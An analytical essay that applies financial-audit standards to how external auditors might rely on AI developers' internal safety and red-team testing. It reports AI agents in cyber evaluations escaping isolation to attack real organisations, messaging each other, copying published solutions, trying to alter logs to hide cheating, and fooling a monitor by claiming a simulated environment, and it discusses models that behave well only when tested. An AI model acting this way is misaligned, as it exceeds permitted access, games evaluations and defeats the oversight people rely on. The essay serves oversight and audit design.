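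People with strong convictions also leave. ABC15 reports that Mrinank Sharma, the head of Safeguards Research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter in which he wrote that "the world is in peril" and suggested that it had become hard to make the company's principles guide its actions. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), David Robinson of OpenAI's Safety Systems team resigned in September and criticised the company's "unimpeded optimism" in The Atlantic. Such resignations warn the public, but they also take some of the people most likely to resist pressure off the team. The auditor then relies on the staff who stay and has no way to measure how firmly they would resist it.

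Researchers' own convictions can bias their results. A researcher who is sure that a model is dangerous may count a trivial answer as serious help to an attacker. Another who believes the world is safer if their company leads in AI may tolerate a weak safeguard to preserve that lead. An auditor can catch the first error more easily because the researcher will present the alarming answer for inspection, while the second leaves a report that shows no problem.

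The wording of ISA 610 also counts against conviction as a substitute, because paragraph 16 sets a minimum for objectivity with no exception for people of strong character. The closest paragraph A7 comes to personal commitment is its factor on professional membership, which concerns rules that require members to be objective and that others can enforce. Under A7, company policies can achieve the same, but a social media post cannot. An auditor can reasonably take an alarming finding more seriously when it comes from a committed safety researcher, but the researcher's commitment should not give a reassuring finding more weight.

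### Safeguards that would lower the threat

Board control over hiring, pay and dismissal would address the largest threat. A board committee could approve the appointment and removal of the red team's head, and hear from any safety employee before managers dismiss them. It could also pay testers in cash instead of shares, although this would make the job less attractive than engineering when the company's value is rising. OpenAI's committee has had the power to delay releases since 2024, but the published accounts of the October dismissals do not show it using any comparable power over employment.

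Protected channels to auditors partly exist, such as Anthropic's instruction to share information with METR and the right of OpenAI's assessors to talk to its researchers. Neither helps much if staff suspect that managers will later judge a conversation improper. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary on the dispute, thezvi points out that OpenAI would endorse open dialogue with outsiders whether or not it meant it, and treats clear, good rules on such contacts as an early test. ISA 610 is a model for such rules. Before internal auditors give direct assistance, paragraph 33 requires the company to agree in writing not to intervene in their work, and the internal auditors to agree in writing to tell the external auditor about any threat to their objectivity. An AI auditor could ask for the same two documents before interviewing a red team or watching it run a test. The company's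 document should also promise not to discipline anyone for an answer given to the auditor in good faith.

The law gives whistleblowers some protection. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a person in the company with authority over the employee or power to investigate, but it does not list external auditors. A red-teamer who tells an auditor that a test ended two weeks early may also not be reporting a danger specific enough to qualify. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and pass its reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. These protections may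 not last. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would override most state AI laws and might or might not spare the whistleblower rules. The House Democrats asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. Such a promise would go further than the statute.

Rotation is the least developed of the safeguards. Moving testers between models would keep them from becoming attached to one release and let newcomers question old judgments. Moving them into product teams would do the opposite, as research on internal auditors groomed for management suggests. Gomez and colleagues propose a cooling-off period before someone who built a control can audit it. But frequent rotation loses expertise, because a red-teamer who has spent a year on one kind of safeguard usually knows where to attack it.

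Of the four, the protected channel is the one an auditor can obtain most quickly, because the auditor can require it in the contract and refuse the work otherwise. The auditor can also test it during the audit by asking several red-team members, separately and without their managers present, which of their findings are missing from the report.

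## Whether safety teams have the skill and the working discipline

A red-teamer who is free to report everything can still run a poor test, so an auditor also has to judge the team's competence and discipline, whether or not the team counts as an internal audit function.

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 provide unusually good evidence about safety teams' skill and working discipline. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests, and described how their staff had set up and supervised those tests. Both accounts are self-reported, and developers that disclosed nothing may have been no more careful.

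### Lapses in two developers' cybersecurity tests

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some of the model's safeguards to measure its full ability, and relied on isolating the test from the internet. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report shows that the company had three chances to intervene before the attack. In May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. On 5 July, responders found that agents had compromised a shared service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests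 on 7 July.

The responders on 27 June had worked out that agents were leaving each other messages. More than a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of it until a week after the event, and that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

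Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a lapse in how the tests were set up. Anthropic's instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that built the test environment, had left access open without either company knowing. Three models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic concedes that carefully checking the access paths and monitoring the logs live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

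The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found all three by the next day. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argued in a letter to the company that nothing in its answers suggests its own systems would have caught them. Anthropic's follow-up assessment partly supports this criticism. It ran one of its after-the-fact monitors on the records of the three incidents, and the monitor would probably have missed the most worrying one because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions with that reasoning included and about 50 per cent without it.

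A badly contained test may still produce a correct score, but the supervision that would have caught these attacks is also how a safety team learns what the score means. OpenAI found that its agents were searching for published solutions instead of solving the tasks as intended. If nobody reads the logs, a copied answer can count as evidence of skill, and the company may report an ability that its model has not shown.

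### Whether the teams have the skills

Under paragraph A8 of ISA 610, the first factor in judging the competence of an internal audit function as a whole is whether it has enough resources for the size of the company and the nature of its operations. At an AI developer, the volume of test records matters as much as the size of the company. Each run in the Anthropic incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. When Anthropic widened its search, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, and its Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. People can't read that much, so an auditor should ask how many staff examine the flags and how long they spend on each.

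Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company's staff were producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, faster than its systems could vet them. The company froze changes for roughly a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for defects. In a separate effort, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic could evidently find people for its priorities, but it admits that its security work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

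The teams' greatest strength is their knowledge of the models. OpenAI gave its agents reasoning budgets that in some cases far exceeded those in its public products, so a low score is less likely to result from too little reasoning. After its incidents, Anthropic restarted models from chosen points in the transcripts and edited the evidence to see whether their behaviour changed. It also studied the models' internal activity for signs that their written reasoning was misleading. Few audit firms could do either kind of analysis, and both require access to the model that outsiders rarely have.

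A team's knowledge of biology or security is separate from its other skills. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, criticises reports that describe a model as scoring "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. Beating first-year students on a virology test means much less than beating working virologists. An auditor could learn a lot about a team's expertise in biology by asking who chose the comparison group and whether that person had worked in a laboratory.

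Developers get some of their security expertise from outside firms. Anthropic uses outside partners partly because they offer more varied test scenarios than it could build alone, and OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. ISA 610 accepts outsourced work, so using contractors need not count against a team. But someone at the developer has to know enough to check the contractor's work, and nobody at Anthropic established whether its contractor's environment was offline.

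A company may have all the necessary skills but in different departments. OpenAI's responders knew enough about security to trace the June alert to its source. Judging how serious it was also required knowledge of how agents behave when they cooperate, which alignment researchers were more likely to have. OpenAI has since concluded that such cases can require its alignment, safety, security and post-training teams together. An auditor assessing the function as a whole should therefore ask who joins an investigation, as well as what skills the company's staff have.

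Of the skills safety teams need, audit skills are the most doubtful. Auditors learn not to accept an explanation from the person they are examining without other evidence. In its July account, Anthropic attributed the attacks largely to its models' belief that they were in a simulation, because the models repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning. After further experiments, it decided that the reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model had written. It was working quickly to disclose the incidents, and it corrected the mistake itself, but a trained auditor would probably have treated the model's explanation as a claim to test from the start.

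Financial auditors usually judge training in part by professional qualifications, and paragraph A8 lists membership of a body that enforces standards and continuing education. AI red-teaming has no established equivalent. Security testers can earn certificates in attacking conventional computer systems, but no professional body can expel a red-teamer for searching carelessly or failing to keep a log. A team without such credentials is not automatically disqualified, because they only inform the auditor's judgment. The auditor would have to rely more on the team's track record, for instance by comparing its past findings with the weaknesses that others discovered after release.

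### Signs of a disciplined approach

Paragraph A10 distinguishes an internal audit function from other monitoring in a company by its systematic and disciplined approach. The factors in paragraph A11 are whether documented procedures exist, are adequate and are used by staff, and whether the function has quality control. For a safety test, an auditor can turn these factors into a list of records to request.

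| Record | What it lets the auditor establish |
|---|---|
| Test plan with thresholds, dated before the first run | Whether staff chose the pass mark before they saw the scores |
| Exact model version, instructions and surrounding software | Whether the safety claim covers the model that staff tested |
| Complete logs, stored where the model can't alter them | How the model obtained its score |
| Prompts tried, computing budget and attempts per task | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak effort |
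| Register of every run, including failed and abandoned ones | Whether staff left out inconvenient results |
| Grading rules and the grader's measured error rate | How many scores may be wrong, and in which direction |
| Notes by a reviewer who did not run the test | Whether anyone challenged the method and conclusion |
| Earlier drafts of the report, with reasons for changes | Whether findings became milder before publication |

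Thresholds need a date, because they are easy to adjust afterwards, and a sensible basis. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. Its creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. If all 198 are, a perfect model would score only 78 per cent, so no model could reach a warning threshold of 80 per cent. The auditor should ask whether staff checked that the tasks were solvable before they set the threshold. Those 198 tasks also made the test less safe, since they accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

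The exact model version matters because results can change a great deal during training. Anthropic scored how readily its models reasoned their way to a convenient conclusion from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average for Claude Opus 5 fell from about 4.4 early in one stage of training to about 1.9 midway through it. The software around the model matters too. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it used the instructions and software from its public products. A test report that gives only the model's name could therefore describe any of several different systems.

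Developers have to protect their logs from the model itself. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records so that the automatic grader would not notice cheating. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. An auditor could accept that finding only after learning where the company stores the logs and who or what can write to them.

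A register of runs lets the auditor check that the records are complete. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, but it missed others. In August, while collecting records for METR, the company found the transcripts it had missed, which revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, which counts in its favour, but it had no reliable list of which tests had run with internet access, so it could not at first tell whether its search was complete. An auditor could compare the bills for computing time with the list of runs, much as a financial auditor compares delivery notes with invoices.

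The number of harmful runs is a poor measure of how often the set-up failed. Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, led to the three incidents that Anthropic first reported. A run with open internet access would have caused no incident if the model never looked for a way out, but the staff's check on the environment would have failed just as badly, so the auditor needs to know how many runs had the wrong configuration.

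Graders need testing because developers increasingly use models to score other models. For its scale of convenient reasoning, Anthropic reported that the model grader "seemed well calibrated" when people reviewed individual transcripts. This is better than no check, but an auditor can't tell from it how often the grader and people disagreed. If people marked 200 transcripts independently and the grader disagreed on 30, the auditor could see which direction the errors went and decide whether they mattered. The errors could all favour the model being scored. The monitor that accepted Claude's claim to be in a simulation erred in that direction.

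Independent review also has to be more than a formality. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. An auditor who checks only that someone reviewed each warning would miss this. Sampling the dismissed warnings would reveal more than sampling the accepted ones.

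A control that worked in a test may not be running in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. Even an excellent test of the filters would have missed this, because the problem was where the company applied them. A disciplined team regularly checks that a safeguard is active wherever the safety claim assumes it is.

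### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its internal tests, while it wrote new procedures. By default, cyber tests must now run in an isolated environment without internet access, and staff or partners must verify this before every evaluation. They must also confirm that each task is solvable and state which systems the model may touch. A monitor must watch each run, stop it if the model goes beyond those limits, and alert a person. Anthropic asks every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the same practices.

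OpenAI extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had concentrated on internal coding, to training and evaluations. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop.

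These are the documented procedures that paragraph A11 calls for, and they address the lapses well. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack reached Hugging Face. However, an auditor should not accept this as proof that the monitoring now works, because OpenAI tuned it with knowledge of the incident. Automated testing similarly reassured the auditors in Farkas and Hirsch's experiment. Parts of OpenAI's plan, including a tool to halt evaluations across the company, were still under development when it published the report.

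Before relying on the new monitoring systems, an auditor would want several months of records showing the alerts, how quickly staff responded, how many runs they stopped, and the reasons they gave for letting others continue. If a company reports no alerts in that time, its models may have behaved well, but the auditor should first check that the monitor was switched on.

Much of this was established risk management practice before the incidents. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish unsolved scientific problems from failures to implement practices that experts already agree on. Their examples of ordinary planning include defining a system's boundaries and setting safety goals such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life". Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. An auditor can reasonably blame a team for failing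 to check that configuration, but not for lacking a method that does not yet exist.

### Scripted tests and open-ended red-teaming

Most of the skill in a scripted evaluation goes into the design, which the auditor can read. Once a biologist and an engineer have written the questions, the grading rules and the instructions to the model, a careful junior colleague can run the test. If the staff follow the script and keep the logs, the records show nearly everything that matters.

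In open-ended red-teaming, the most skilled testers can be less disciplined than others. A gifted attacker might notice an odd phrase in one reply, abandon the plan to follow it up for an afternoon, and not record the ten ideas that failed. A less gifted team might record every step of a shallow search. The gifted attacker would probably find more weaknesses, but the other team would leave better documentation. ISA 610 would bar the auditor from using the gifted attacker's work if the auditor judged the approach undisciplined, though AS 2605 is more lenient.

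Making red-teamers follow a script would solve the documentation problem but make their work less useful, so it is better to record what they do without prescribing it. Before the exercise, the team could write down what harm it will try to cause, what counts as success or partial success, which systems are in scope, and how much time and computing power it has. Software could then record every prompt and reply, and testers would only need to add a sentence when they changed approach, explaining what they had tried and why they stopped.

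When testing ends, the team could list the kinds of attack it tried and those it did not reach, with the hours spent on each and the reason it stopped. For example, it might report that four testers, two of them with experience of attacking filters, spent 200 hours on six ways of disguising a request and ran out of time before trying languages other than English. An auditor could then judge how much the lack of a successful attack means and ask another tester to start with the other languages. The auditor still couldn't conclude that a cleverer attacker would have failed.

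Complete logs also make it possible to rerun part of an open-ended session. During one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in that transcript, it continued the attack in most cases, so the good outcome seems to have been partly luck. A red-team report of a single refusal could be misleading for the same reason, and an auditor could discover this only if the team had saved the session and still had that version of the model.

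### Standards for reporting evaluations

Researchers have proposed several standards for what developers should publish about their tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most relevant to the claim about biological weapons. It targets reports that compare models with humans only vaguely or not at all, and reports that give results only for models with their safeguards already applied. A model that refuses every dangerous question will score badly on a biology test, but readers may learn little from that score about what the model could do if someone got around the refusals.

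*EvalCards* (2025) covers evaluations of general-purpose models more broadly and focuses on whether outsiders can reproduce a result, understand it and hold someone accountable for it. For each ability tested, the developer should report the benchmark, score, metric and prompting method. It should also report which languages it tested and, for a model that accepts both images and text, whether the result involved both. An auditor would need all of this to repeat the test, so a developer that can't supply it from its files has probably not kept adequate records.

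*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate proposal despite the similar name, measures how complete the reporting is. It scores the documentation for each benchmark result from 0 to 1 against 28 fields and shows how many fields are missing. When two reports' scores for the same model, benchmark and metric differ by more than 5 per cent, it flags the difference and shows how the test conditions differed. An auditor could use these flags to choose which tests to examine, with almost no extra work.

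The completeness score measures whether the documentation is sufficient to interpret a result, not whether the test was rigorous, so a well-documented bad test could score highly. The flags for differing scores do not account for chance variation. If a model succeeds half the time and each developer runs the test 60 times, each result has a standard error of more than six percentage points, so a five-point gap may be due to chance.

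*Evaluation Cards* deliberately gives developers no grades, pass marks or rankings, and nobody seems to have published scores of the main system cards against STREAM. An auditor therefore can't yet look up whether a developer reports its biological tests well, and would have to check each requirement. It would be worth checking the internal test file as well as the system card. If the file meets the standard and the card doesn't, the developer has chosen to publish less than it knows. If neither does, the team may never have recorded the information.

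### Which internal work would pass today

Scripted capability evaluations are the most likely to meet both the skill and discipline conditions, because a developer's staff know how to get the best performance from their models and the tests leave a clear record. For the biological claim, an auditor could accept the team's skill if a qualified biologist helped to design the questions and choose the human comparison. The discipline would be adequate if the plan predated the results, the logs covered every run, and the staff tested the released version or explained how the tested version differed from it. Large developers have the resources to meet these requirements, but the auditor still has to check the records to see whether a particular team did.

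Auditors could accept safeguard tests that use a fixed set of requests under similar conditions. They would also need evidence that the safeguard was running on the products and accounts the claim covers. They would be unwise to assume this of any developer, given the gap in Anthropic's biological filters.

An auditor can rely on a red team's successful attack even if the team is disorganised, provided the transcript is genuine and the attack works on the version in question. Today, an auditor usually could not rely on a search that found no successful attack, unless the team kept the kind of record described above. This is awkward for developers, because such searches are the evidence of safety they most want to cite.

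Cyber tests in which a model works alone for hours would not have passed before August 2026 at OpenAI or Anthropic, because staff did not supervise them closely enough or review enough of the records. The companies could make some of the old results usable by checking the logs for copied answers and open connections. Tests under the new procedures may pass once the companies have enough records to show that staff follow those procedures. Other developers that run similar tests should expect an auditor to ask for the same review.

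Tests of whether a model will behave well on its own initiative are the furthest from meeting the standard for auditors to rely on them. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that in its incidents. It had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, though it has since added one. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic warns that uncertainty about the set-up makes it hard to know how concerning the lower figure is. It describes designing tests that predict real behaviour as an open research problem. An auditor could therefore find that the team running these tests is skilled and keeps excellent records, and still have no basis for treating its results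 as evidence that the model will behave safely after release.

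## How much of the auditor's own testing internal work can replace

Even if a developer's safety team can report bad results freely, has the skills for its tests and keeps good records, the external auditor must still decide which planned tests to shorten or drop because of the team's work. Under ISA 610, that decision depends mainly on how much judgment a test takes and how likely the claim being tested is to be wrong.

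### Judgment and risk

Under paragraph 18, the more judgment a task takes, the less the external auditor can use internal work for it. This applies to planning and running a test as well as evaluating its evidence. A single piece of work often contains both easy and difficult steps. In paragraph A38, the IAASB gives the example of a company that may have overstated what its customers owe. The external auditor could ask an internal auditor, working under direction, to check that a list sorts the unpaid invoices correctly by age. But the external auditor has to decide from that list whether the company has set aside enough for customers who will never pay, because that takes more than limited judgment.

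An AI auditor could divide the work of a safety test in the same way. The developer's staff would run the test and record the scores, and the auditor would decide whether the questions were hard enough and what the scores mean.

Paragraph A19 requires the external auditor, not the internal staff, to decide where errors are likely, whether the tests were sufficient, whether significant estimates are reasonable, and whether disclosures are adequate. At an AI developer, the auditor would have to rank the ways someone could misuse the model, decide whether staff tried hard enough to bring out its abilities, and judge whether the system card states the conditions of each test. The auditor would also have to evaluate any claim that the model gives no serious help to an attacker, which resembles an accounting estimate because it depends on a guess about what a skilled and patient person could do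 with the model.

As the risk of error rises, the auditor needs more persuasive evidence and has to gather more of it directly. Paragraph A21 limits the use of internal work on significant risks to procedures that involve little judgment. Even where the risk is merely "other than low", internal work alone is unlikely to be enough, so an auditor could skip direct testing only on low-risk matters. The claim about biological weapons should count as a significant risk at any frontier developer, because an error could be catastrophic and each new model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked.

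### Grading a developer's internal work

The grades below apply these two factors to six kinds of internal work, assuming that the claim carries a significant risk. They rest on an analogy, since the IAASB was writing about financial accounts.

| Internal work | Judgment it takes | What it could replace | What the auditor still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release-gate records | Little | Most checks that staff followed the release procedure | Look for releases that have no record |
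| Scripted benchmark run | Little to run, a lot to design | Most of the repeated runs | Judge the questions, threshold and elicitation, and run part of the test |
| Safeguard error rates | Some, in choosing requests and marking replies | Most tests with routine requests | Add new requests and mark a sample of replies again |
| Expert red-teaming | A lot throughout | Reruns of known attacks | Search for new attacks |
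| Human uplift study | A lot in design and interpretation | Collecting the data | Judge the design and what the result means |
| Conclusion that the risk is acceptable | Nothing but judgment | Nothing | Reach a conclusion independently |

Release-gate records are the minutes and sign-offs that staff produce when a model needs approval. They are close to the tests of regulatory compliance that the IAASB lists as usable in paragraph A16, so the auditor can rely on them most. This saves little work, however, because a developer that releases a major model every 110 days or so has only three or four major releases a year, and an auditor can read every file. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, recommends examining items individually where the auditor can't justify the risk of sampling.

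A release that bypassed the gate would leave no approval record to check. The PCAOB points out that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones, and suggests starting from another source, such as shipping documents when looking for unrecorded sales. The equivalent at an AI developer would be to start from the log of running models and trace each one back to its approval.

Relying on the developer's scripted benchmarks would save the auditor more work. Running several thousand questions through a model many times takes computing power and time but little judgment, even when the risk is significant. However, the score depends largely on which questions the developer chose and how much effort it put into elicitation, so the auditor has to assess both directly.

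Measuring a safeguard's error rate takes more judgment, because someone has to choose the requests and decide whether a borderline reply counts as harmful. The PCAOB suggests grouping similar items and sampling from each group, which can reduce the total number of tests. For a misuse filter, the groups might be plain requests, disguised requests and non-English requests. The auditor could accept the developer's figures for plain requests and focus its own testing on the other groups.

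Logs are often missing in this work, and the PCAOB's rule for missing documents handles this well. If the auditor's conclusion would hold even if every missing item were an error, the auditor does not need to examine those items. Otherwise the auditor needs another source of evidence and should also consider what the gap implies about management. A developer that can't produce the transcripts for 200 of 5,000 filter tests may be unable to claim an error rate below 1 per cent, since those 200, counted as errors, are already 4 per cent of the total.

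Accounting's benchmarks for a tolerable error rate don't transfer to safeguards. For an auditor who plans to depend heavily on a control and runs no other tests of it, the PCAOB suggests tolerating failures in perhaps 5 per cent of cases or fewer. A company can accept that rate because a payment without an approval signature is often still a proper payment. An attacker, however, looks for the cases where a filter fails. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who made 14 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

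Expert red-teaming takes judgment at every step, so under paragraph A21 a developer's search that found nothing can't replace the auditor's own search when the risk is significant. But the auditor can use the developer's work for the mechanical parts of red-teaming, such as a junior tester's reruns of a known working attack on every later version of the model.

In a human uplift study, researchers give one group of people the model and another group only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, and compare how well the groups perform a task related to the danger. Recording the results may be routine, but deciding who takes part, how long they have and which task stands in for the real danger takes judgment. The auditor can rarely repeat such a study, because it takes recruits and often months of work. A study may also find no difference only because it was too small. If the model raised the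 success rate from 10 to 30 per cent, a study with 20 people in each group would fail to detect the difference more than half the time using the usual statistical test.

The developer's conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable can't replace any of the auditor's own testing, because it is the claim being audited. The auditor can check the developer's reasoning for gaps but has to reach its own conclusion.

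### The audit risk model

The grades show which work an auditor may use, but not how many tests it saves. Auditors have a simple model for that. IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, from the international federation that publishes the IAASB's standards, makes audit risk "a function of" the risk of material error and detection risk, which is the chance that the auditor's tests miss an error that exists. In practice, auditors often multiply the two:

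audit risk = risk of error × detection risk

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a developer's claim about a safeguard is wrong, and will accept a 0.05 chance that the claim is wrong and the tests miss it. Detection risk, the chance that the tests miss the problem if the claim is wrong, can then be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.10. If the claim is wrong and each independent trial has a 5 per cent chance of showing the failure, the chance that *n* trials all miss it is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 0.10 at 45 trials.

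Suppose the developer's staff have already tested the safeguard and found nothing, and that their test would miss a real failure 40 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent of the auditor's, the chance that both miss the failure is 0.4 × 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of trials the auditor runs. This falls below 0.10 at 28 trials, so an auditor who relies on the developer's test can run 28 trials instead of 45.

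The result depends heavily on the assumed 40 per cent miss rate. If the staff's test would miss 80 per cent of failures, an auditor who stopped at 28 trials would face an audit risk of about 0.095, nearly twice the target. The miss rate also depends on how rare the failure is. If a failure shows in 5 per cent of trials, about 18 trials would miss it 40 per cent of the time. If it shows in only 1 per cent, the same 18 trials would miss it 83 per cent of the time, and the auditor would need 212 trials with reliance, compared with 230 alone. An auditor who hears that an internal test "catches most failures" should therefore ask how rare those failures were.

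Internal work that the auditor treats as a control affects the control risk part of the risk model. IFAC divides the risk of material error into inherent risk, the risk before any controls, and control risk, the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct an error in time. If a red team would find 60 per cent of failures and its colleagues would repair them, the risk of error falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the tolerable detection risk rises to 0.25, and the auditor again needs 28 trials. The number of trials is the same, but the auditor needs different evidence, including confirmation that the repairs happened. It would be a serious mistake to count the same team both as a control and as a source of test results, which would cut the number of trials to 10.

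Under the model, an auditor could sometimes do no testing of their own. For example, an internal test that missed only 10 per cent of failures would meet the target alone. ISA 610 doesn't allow this. The auditor must repeat some of the internal work and, unless the risk is low, will normally have to run some tests directly.

Even when the auditor meets the target, a claim that passes has more than a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. A wrong claim passes 45 trials about one time in ten. If true claims always pass, about 9 per cent of the claims that pass will be wrong. Readers of the audit report probably care more about that figure than about the auditor's target.

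### Flaws that the developer and the auditor share

The saving in the example depends on the auditor being able to catch what the developer's staff miss. But both may miss a failure for the same reason, for example because they use the same set of questions or the same model to grade the answers. The most troubling case is a model that can tell when it is being tested and behaves well during tests. Neither the developer's trials nor the auditor's would reveal that failure, however many they ran.

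Suppose that if the claim is wrong, there is a 0.05 chance that such a flaw defeats both parties. Detection risk then has two parts:

detection risk = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>

The auditor now needs 40 trials with reliance on the internal work and 58 without. If the chance of a shared flaw is 0.10, the first part alone uses up the whole allowance, and no number of trials can meet the target.

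| Chance of a shared flaw | Trials needed without reliance | Trials needed with reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 58 | 40 |
| 0.10 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The internal work still saves about as many trials when there is a 0.05 chance of a shared flaw, 18 instead of 17. But that chance takes up part of the allowance, so each party's remaining tests have to be better. In general, trials can meet the target only if the chance of a shared flaw is lower than the target divided by the risk of error. That means below about 0.05 for a claim the auditor considers almost certainly wrong.

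The numbers are invented. Nobody can measure the chance of a shared flaw by running more of the same trials, so whether an audit is demanding or impossible may depend on a probability that the auditor can only estimate by judgment. An auditor who can't defend an estimate below the limit should say so and not present a large number of clean trials as conclusive.

In the Anthropic tests described earlier, neither the company nor the contractor that built the test environment knew that it was connected to the internet. An auditor who accepted the same instructions without checking them would have made the same mistake, and more test runs would not have corrected it unless someone checked the connection.

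Financial auditors have a related concept, nonsampling risk, which covers every reason for missing an error other than testing too few items. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who writes to customers to confirm recorded debts. This can't reveal an unrecorded debt, even if the auditor writes to every customer on the list. In the text that applies until 15 December 2026, the PCAOB says that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. This is plausible for unrecorded debts, because auditors know other procedures that would find them, but less plausible for a model that recognises tests, because closer supervision of the testers doesn't change the model's ability to recognise tests.

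A different kind of test helps more than extra trials. The auditor might examine the model's internal activity for signs that it detects that it is being tested, or compare its behaviour in tests with records of ordinary use. Suppose the chance of a shared flaw is 0.10 and such a test would expose the flaw half the time. The part of detection risk that no trial can reduce then falls to 0.05, and the auditor can meet the target with 39 trials while still using the internal work. IFAC distinguishes the sufficiency of evidence, which is its quantity, from its appropriateness, which is its relevance and reliability, and more trials increase only the quantity.

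### Formal models of reliance

Accounting researchers have built more elaborate models of how much weight an internal audit function's work deserves. Krishnamoorthy (2001) used Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and treated the internal auditors' reliability as another source of uncertainty. He found that the value of an internal audit report is highly sensitive to reporting bias, the tendency to misreport findings, and that the size of the effect depends on the internal auditors' competence.

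The trial example, although much simpler than his model, shows how this can happen. Suppose staff would find 60 per cent of failures but suppress a quarter of the bad results. A real failure would then produce a clean report 55 per cent of the time instead of 40, and the auditor would need 34 trials instead of 28. If staff would find only 10 per cent of failures, the same suppression would raise the number of trials from 43 to 44. Suppression matters more when a team is skilled, because the team finds more failures that could be suppressed. An auditor who is impressed by a red team's ability should therefore check more carefully who can edit its reports.

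Krishnamoorthy (2002), in *A Multistage Approach to External Auditors' Evaluation of the Internal Audit Function*, extended a multistage approach to the three factors identified in auditing standards and earlier studies: objectivity, competence and work performance. Earlier attempts to rank these factors had produced conflicting results. Krishnamoorthy concluded that ranking them is futile, because the importance of each depends on the others and on whether the evidence about them agrees or conflicts. This suggests that a checklist with fixed weights would mislead an AI auditor. For example, a strong reporting line is worth less if the team could not have found the failure anyway.

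The third model uses belief functions, a method that lets an auditor leave some belief uncommitted when there is little evidence either way. In *An Analytical Model For External Auditor Evaluation Of The Internal Audit Function*, Desai, Roberts and Srivastava (2010) found that a sound model has to join the three factors with "and", so that the function is strong only if all three are, which is consistent with paragraph 16 of ISA 610. But they also found that when the factors are closely related, the function can still be rated strong despite negative evidence about one factor, as long as belief in the other two is high. Under paragraph A9 of ISA 610, high competence cannot make up for insufficient objectivity, or the reverse.

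The model and paragraph A9 conflict less than they seem to, because the model deals with uncertain evidence about a factor, while paragraph A9 deals with a factor the auditor has found inadequate. If a red team is skilled and keeps good records, one ambiguous report of pressure from managers may not prove that the team lacks objectivity. But if the auditor has established that there was such pressure, the team's skill can't make up for it.

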